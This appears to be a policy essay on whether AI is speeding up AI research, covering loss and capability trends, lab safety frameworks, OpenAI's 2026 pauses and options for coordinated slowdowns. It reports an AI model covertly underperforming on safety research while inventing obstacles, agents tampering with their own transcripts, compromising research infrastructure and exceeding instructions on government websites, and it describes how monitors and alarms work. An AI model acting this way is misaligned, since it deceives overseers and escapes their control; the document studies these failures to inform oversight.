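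The measurements may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one divides a passage into 90 tokens instead of 100, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well will have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the new tokenizer could have hidden real progress before 2025 and made the later fall look more sudden, though it would not explain the fall itself. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test dataset is small.

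OpenAI took that dataset from its own code. Because the code is private, a laboratory can't easily tune a model to it the way it might tune one to a public benchmark. But a model trained on a larger share of code would probably predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at other text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains.

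### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and calls loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

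The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss has no counterpart in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. A METR research note of 5 December suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which affects index scores but not loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis. Until researchers test it, a sevenfold change in loss can't be read as a sevenfold change in how quickly models become more useful.

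### How much of the speed-up AI research explains

The dates of the changes limit how much credit AI can receive.

| Measure | Start of faster trend | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | around 2024 | doubling time from 7 months to about 3.5–4 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9 times as fast |
| Anthropic's version of the index | October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast |

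AI's help with research can explain almost none of the acceleration that began in 2024. In early 2025, experienced developers in METR's trial were still slower with AI than without it. Reasoning models better explain both of the earlier changes.

Amodei estimated that AI's total speed-up at Anthropic was about 5% in mid-2025 and 15% to 20% in February 2026. If those estimates are right, AI could not have caused most of a near-doubling in the pace of progress that began in October 2025, though it may have become the main reason the faster pace continued. METR reached a similar view and credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR considered an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times plausible, so an 80% share would mean AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast. The true figure could be below that range if late-arriving reasoning training explains more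 of the acceleration than METR thinks.

OpenAI has published no comparable estimate for its loss. Spud drew on two years of earlier research, so AI had less opportunity to help with it than with later models. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so even he places AI's largest effect on pre-training in the future.

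No series yet shows doubling times that keep shrinking. The clearest changes look like single increases in slope, and the newest one, in OpenAI's loss, has lasted less than a year. Cotra calculates that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The data fit a lasting twofold increase about as well as they fit compounding acceleration.

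## The institutional conditions for letting AI develop AI

The speed of future AI progress depends partly on decisions that can't be predicted from measurements of models. Before AI can develop AI without people, a laboratory has to decide how much of the AI's work it will accept unchecked and which models may work on their successors. Rivals and governments can make those decisions easier or harder.

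### Review and monitoring

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If reviewers spend the same number of hours as before, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as its staff's, they will stop writing code and only review it. Unlike a shortage of chips, the company could remove this bottleneck immediately, by merging Claude's changes unread. More errors would then go undetected, because Anthropic's automated reviewer missed most of the bugs in the company's own test.

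Pachocki similarly expects progress to be limited by how much confidence there is in monitoring. Reading a model's chain of thought works best if training does not target that reasoning. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Pachocki hopes to add monitors that examine activity inside the neural network.

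The attack on Hugging Face exposed another weakness. A monitor that reads agents' transcripts is of little use if the agents can rewrite them. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built afterwards. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which search the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish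 that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory that monitored all its agents this way could run about 83% as many of them (1 ÷ 1.2), which would hardly slow an intelligence explosion. Relying on people to answer the alarms is more likely to slow it. If a million agents worked around the clock and the system raised one serious false alarm per million hours of their work, staff would get one every hour. With 20 million agents, they would get one every three minutes, and the laboratory would have to let AI judge the alarms too or run fewer agents.

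### Automated safety research

Pachocki's plan for keeping self-improvement safe depends on AI doing much of the safety work. He wants the increasingly automated research process to produce new alignment methods and help build the case that each more capable model is safe. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its best models had been doing some of this work badly without flagging it.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

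The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

A laboratory could make up for the lost output by running about 1.6 times as many attempts. The concealment does more damage, because researchers can't tell a safety method that failed from one the model never properly tried. Two months earlier, Pachocki had written that Astra was "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be true on average, but the newer model had acquired a fault the older one lacked. A good general record of alignment is therefore not enough to qualify a model for safety research.

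Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, the people who write them consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

### What the safety frameworks permit

Anthropic's policy is one of three voluntary frameworks in which leading laboratories set out which AI abilities call for stronger safeguards. The others are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025). All three include a threshold for automated AI research.

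| Company | Threshold | What it triggers | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Outside review of a heavily redacted risk report; delay in two situations that depend on rivals | No promise to meet its own industry-wide recommendations alone |
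| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Room to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Tighter security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |

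Anthropic made the largest changes in 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it published a new policy without the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic therefore removed the commitment just as it was becoming likely to matter, though the timing doesn't show that the approaching threshold caused the change, since a rewrite of that size must have started earlier.

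Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would be unable to do safety research on the best models. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated AI research, it plans to log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. Under them, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even teams backed by leading states could not steal its models, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe.

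Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model above the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case. It would then have to match their safeguards before continuing.

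Neither situation describes late 2026 well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matches Anthropic's best public model, and Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. So if Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold, as METR's findings suggest, the policy probably doesn't require the company to stop, but Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. If it justified going ahead largely by citing the risks its rivals already pose, both its board and the independent trust that helps oversee it would have to approve.

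Anthropic also adjusted the threshold twice. In April it made clear that AI progress has to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain (9²) in a year. In July it added that AI doesn't cross the threshold by offsetting a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI keeps it at the old speed, Anthropic wouldn't count that as doubling. This fits the policy's aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it also means that if ideas are getting harder to find, AI could take over most of the research without crossing the threshold.

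OpenAI's critical threshold is much higher. Progress would have to become five times as fast and stay that fast for months, so the doubling that METR found at Anthropic would not be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not specified its response to critical capabilities. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that in the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only risk category without an outside evaluator. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold and what to do about it. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework also left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

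In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment more fully. Around the same time, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are the best available evidence of what happens when a laboratory holds back its newest models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that lets models run code during training. It soon restored the service with tighter limits, but for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Other research and product work continued. Most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class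 models between 20 July and 6 August was done to test the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and moved the model's work to more secure environments. According to OpenAI, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by about 2%.

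OpenAI concluded that restricted chips "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Its experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. A rule that covers only one class of model can therefore leave a laboratory almost as busy as before. The restrictions may still have affected progress, because experiments on weaker models may reveal less about the next generation, and some of the best improvements work only at large scale. The figures also cover a single week, before researchers had much time to adapt.

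The pause delayed important work. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that didn't yet meet the new security rules. But OpenAI also showed that it could quickly release a model that had reached its strictest threshold. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had critical hacking abilities, and within days the company was releasing it with stronger safeguards.

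OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, after reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

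Both pauses followed security incidents. Neither was a response to a model crossing OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, so they show little about whether OpenAI would stop for that reason.

### Slowing down together

OpenAI held back in August, but Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In June, Anthropic had written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company pausing alone would mostly change who was in front.

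A joint pause would need several laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also have to verify that the others had stopped, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the equipment used for training has many other uses. Anthropic notes that countries have solved such problems before, for instance in the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that they took decades to build the inspection systems and trust.

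Whether laboratories keep to a joint slowdown can depend on how likely cheating is to be detected. Suppose that each of two laboratories values a joint slowdown at 3 and an open race at 1, but would get 4 by racing in secret while the other slowed down. If its rival detects the cheating with probability *d* and then starts racing too, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d* on average. That is less than 3 only if *d* is above one third. If secret racing could bring a decisive lead worth 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to be above seven ninths. The more a laboratory believes that self-improvement would put the leader out of reach, the better the inspections have to be. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, describes an analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia that also found that rival firms could slow down if they had trust and transparency.

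Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards. He wants these standards to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. In November he proposed industry-wide limits, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

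A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people's abilities grew. At each step, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the level that would trigger this check or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

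Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, because a laboratory could stay within it and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside it, but these would help only if they covered the abilities that perplexity misses, including AI research.

Critics doubt that the companies intend to slow down. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its February decision to drop the unilateral pause commitment. Signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people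 who want AI to develop faster.

Anthropic's conditional offer is consistent with its argument about rivals, but it doesn't require the company to do anything until the others join and someone can verify that they have. The offer is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence of willingness to slow down, because the company gave up training time while its competitors kept going. But the pauses are much smaller than the coordinated slowdown both companies say they would support.

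### What governments could require

An agreement among companies would be easier to sustain if governments could see what was happening inside those companies. Chan and colleagues make this visibility their first priority. Companies use new models internally before anyone else does, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

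The paper suggests mandatory reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies divide their spending between human staff, experiments and AI researchers. Governments could also require outside evaluations before a company uses a model internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

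The second priority is the ability to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could require better monitoring before a company expands its automated research, or limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period. They could also work with data-centre operators on ways to pause specific research workloads. OpenAI's summer figures suggest that such a pause would have to account for how the freed chips were used next. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except one it favoured. Countries would also need to avoid frightening each other, because a state that expected a rival to gain a decisive military lead might threaten or attack that rival first. The paper recommends sharing information about incidents, agreeing on limits and running war games.

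Finally, society would need to prepare for the results. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, safeguards on governments' own use of AI, and better medical defences against engineered diseases. These measures have to be in place beforehand, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

Talks between the United States and China have so far produced little that would constrain AI research. In September 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new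 front*, 2026). According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Even if both sides kept that promise, it would not affect how either country's labs use AI to build AI.

### Preconditions or brakes

An institutional condition is a precondition only if a laboratory that ignored it would fail to speed up. A minimum of control over AI agents qualifies, because no laboratory can improve its models reliably if it can't trust its computers or its experimental results. In July, OpenAI had to shut down part of its training system because its own agents had compromised it.

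That minimum may be well below what safety requires. Astra did worse on safety research than on research to make AI more capable. A laboratory relying on a system with that fault could keep accelerating while its safety work fell further behind, and commercial pressure alone would not force it to notice. If the system instead did all research badly when nobody was checking, self-improvement would stall until someone fixed the problem.

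Human review beyond that minimum, the company frameworks and voluntary pauses can all slow AI development. Competition can push laboratories to drop them, as Anthropic acknowledged in explaining its February decision, though OpenAI's pauses show that this doesn't always happen. Laboratories would also give up more progress by using them as research sped up. At today's pace, a laboratory that pauses for two weeks loses two weeks of progress. If a year's progress took five weeks, as Chan and colleagues calculate could happen, the same pause would let a rival make as much progress as now takes nearly five months.

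Governments could limit automated AI research at every laboratory in their territory, and a verified agreement could do so across borders. As of early December 2026, neither the US nor China has announced such a limit, so the decision to let AI develop AI remains mostly with the companies competing to do it.
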